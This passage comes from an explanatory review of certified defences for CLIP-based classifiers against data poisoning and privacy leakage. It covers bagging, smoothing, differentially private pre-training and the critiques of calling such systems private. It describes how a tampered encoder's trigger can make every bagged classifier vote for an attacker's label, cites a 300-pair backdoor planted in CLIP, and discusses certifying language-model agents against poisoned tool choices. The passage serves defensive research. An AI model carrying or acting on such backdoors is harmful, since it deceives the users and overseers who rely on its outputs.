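Bagging resembles the partition method but trains each of its 1,000 classifiers on a small random sample of the data. A linear probe on CLIP is accurate even with few examples, so the classifiers agree more and the winning label leads the runner-up by a wide margin. Nearest neighbours gives an image the majority label among the training images most similar to it, so each poisoned image can at most add one wrong neighbour and displace one right one. The guarantees in the table are averaged only over correctly classified images, which makes methods that classify few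 images correctly look better than they are.

The gain carried over to Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset. CLIP raised bagging's accuracy there from 7.2% to 62.9%, and raised the average number of poisoned images that bagging is guaranteed to withstand from almost zero to 19.5.

Smoothing benefited less from CLIP. Liu and colleagues write that CLIP enlarges the radius without sacrificing accuracy, but they are comparing it with other smoothed classifiers. An unprotected, fine-tuned CLIP scored 97.0% on STL10, so smoothing lowered its accuracy by about 36 percentage points. They also fixed the noise level σ at 0.25 for the networks without CLIP, but let CLIP use more noise as long as its accuracy stayed at least similar. With less noise, CLIP would have been more accurate and had a smaller radius. On CIFAR-10, the radius rose only from 0.52 to 0.59.

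CLIP's advantage under differential privacy comes largely from having few weights to train. The linear probe has 10,240, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million.

Freezing the encoder also saves time and storage. Bagging took 141 seconds to train with linear probes and 1,860 seconds with fine-tuning, for nearly the same accuracy and guarantee. Storage fell from 338 gigabytes to about 22 megabytes, because all 1,000 classifiers share one encoder. When someone asks for their pictures to be deleted, the owner can retrain the classifier without those pictures. This took 59 seconds with a linear probe and 1,210 seconds with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

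### What the guarantees leave out

The poisoning and privacy guarantees cover only the classifier's own training data, not the images and captions used to train CLIP, and they offer no protection if someone has tampered with the encoder. Liu and colleagues treat both problems as out of scope and assume a clean encoder trained on public data.

A tampered encoder could make a certificate look better. All 1,000 bagged classifiers use the same embeddings, so if a trigger moves a picture's embedding to the attacker's target, they may all vote for the same wrong label. A unanimous vote gives the largest possible vote gap and therefore the largest certificate. The certificate would still correctly guarantee that dozens of poisoned downstream images could not change the label, but the label would already be wrong.

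Smoothing is a partial exception because it applies to the finished system, including the encoder. A trigger shorter than the radius can't change the answer, no matter who planted it. But a trigger like DSBA's, which changes each value by up to 8 levels, can reach a length of 1.7 on a 32×32-pixel image, nearly three times the average radius on CIFAR-10.

### Whether such systems deserve to be called private

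Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling a model "private" when it was trained on web data without privacy protection and then fine-tuned privately. In their example, a company fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 on customers' messages with a strong privacy guarantee (ε = 0.1). When a customer named Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his phone number, the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully reply that its guarantee covers only the messages, and that GPT-2 learned the number from a document Peter had posted years earlier. The company is invented, but GPT-2 did memorise the number.

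Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on data can be harmful even when the data is accessible online. People post photographs for friends, and badly secured surveillance cameras stream footage that nobody meant to publish. If models advertised as private leak such material, the public may also stop trusting differential privacy where it covers all the data, as in a census. The objection is partly about labelling, since the mathematics is correct, but it also matters in practice because vision encoders can memorise their training data.

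They also doubt that the usual tests measure private learning. CIFAR-10's categories all appear in ImageNet, and its pictures come from the web, as CLIP's training images do. Liu and colleagues' private classifier scored 91.8% on CIFAR-10. CLIP's base version scores 91.3% without training on any CIFAR-10 images, according to *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* (Sander, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The sensitive data may therefore have contributed almost nothing to the private classifier's score.

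Medical images would be a better test, since the web contains fewer of them. Tramèr and colleagues cite one large image-text model that scored 59.6% on a set of tissue scans, where guessing gives 50%. They also cite later work in which private fine-tuning on chest X-rays came close to the best non-private results, but that work did not compare it with private training from scratch. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) supports their concern about overlap. It found that for medical images, the kind of picture used in pre-training matters more than the training method.

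Their third objection is that the most accurate models are too large for users' own devices, so people have to send their pictures to a company. This applies less to smaller vision encoders, some of which have under 100 million parameters.

### Training the encoder itself with differential privacy

One answer to the critique is to extend the guarantee to pre-training. DP-SGD needs a separate loss for each image, which a contrastive loss doesn't provide. *ViP* (Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a masked autoencoder, whose loss for one image doesn't depend on the other images. It trains the model first on about a million computer-generated textures, which carry no privacy risk, and then on 233 million LAION images with ε = 8.

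Sander and colleagues instead trained a model, DP-Cap, to predict each picture's caption, which summarises the content and leaves out detail that a masked autoencoder is trained to reconstruct. They used batches of 1.3 million image-caption pairs, because a larger batch reduces the effect of the noise. To compare methods, they trained each one with and without privacy on the same 233 million images, after removing near-duplicates and blurring faces.

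| Training task | ImageNet linear probe, ε = 8 | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden patches (ViP, MAE) | 56.5% | 62.5% |
| Writing captions (DP-Cap, Cap) | 63.4% | 77.5% |

A larger DP-Cap reached 65.8%. In the original ViP experiments, training on the textures alone gave 49.8%, and private training on 233 million photographs raised this only to 55.7%. Private training also reduces accuracy more on harder tests. With ten labelled images per category, DP-Cap scored 31.8% at ε = 8 and 19.9% at ε = 1, compared with 57.9% for ordinary training. DP-Cap's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 7.8%, compared with 62.2% for CLIP.

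Cutting DP-Cap's training set from 233 million pairs to 2.3 million lowered its ten-image score from 31.8% to 8.1%. This is a problem for hospitals, which have the most sensitive images but far fewer of them.

An ε of 8 is a weak formal guarantee, though Sander and colleagues note that models with ε as high as 100 have resisted attacks in practice. The guarantee also applies to each record rather than each person, so if ten near-copies of a photograph remain in the data, the effective ε for that photograph can reach 80.

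In *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) adapted contrastive training instead. In a batch of 2,048 images, adding one image changes the loss of all the others, so even with each gradient limited to length *C*, the sum of the gradients could shift by up to 4,097*C*. Their method, DP-GCL, splits the batch into 128 groups of about 16, compares images only within a group, and limits each group's gradient. One image then shifts the sum by at most 2*C*, so the privacy guarantee requires much less noise.

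A ResNet-18 trained this way from scratch scored 42.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, compared with 35.1% for the best earlier private method and 30.6% for an untrained network. The ordinary SimCLR encoder that Dziedzic and colleagues copied scored 79.0%. DP-GCL did much better at matching photographs of pedestrians to descriptions, raising top-ten accuracy from 15.5% to 65.9%. But that model started from OpenAI's CLIP, so the objection by Tramèr and colleagues applies fully.

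### Poisoned pre-training data

No published method appears to offer a useful certificate against poisoned images in a vision encoder's pre-training data. The defences compared in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) include PatchSearch, which filters suspicious images, and Semantic Shield, which constrains the training of image-text models, but neither comes with a proof.

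In principle, voting could guarantee protection against poisoned pre-training data. A developer would split the data, train an encoder on each part, add a classifier to each encoder and count the votes. But even when all *k* classifiers agree, they can certify a prediction against at most *k*/2 inserted images. Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor in CLIP with 300 poisoned pairs, so covering that attack would take at least 600 encoders. Splitting their dataset of 3 million pairs would leave each encoder with 5,000, far too few to learn much, and every query would have to run through all 600 encoders.

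Another approach is to calculate bounds on the weights that a limited amount of poisoned data could produce. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) develops such bounds for ordinary training. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that these bounds become too loose to be useful within a few training steps and have so far been tested only on small networks.

Differential privacy also limits poisoning, since each poisoned pair is one record, but each additional pair multiplies the bound by e^ε. At ε = 1, three poisoned pairs can make an error chosen by the attacker at most about 20 times more likely. At ε = 8, the factor is about 26 billion, which is too large to guarantee any useful protection. With 300 pairs, the guarantee is useless even at ε = 1.

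Certified protection against poisoning is somewhat further along for language models than for image encoders. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) splits the training data among several models and combines their outputs. It certifies an AI agent's choice of software tools when 0.5% of the data is poisoned, and it cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Language models trained on different parts of the data can vote on a word or a tool. Separately trained image encoders produce vectors with unrelated axes, so they can vote only once they are applied to a downstream task.
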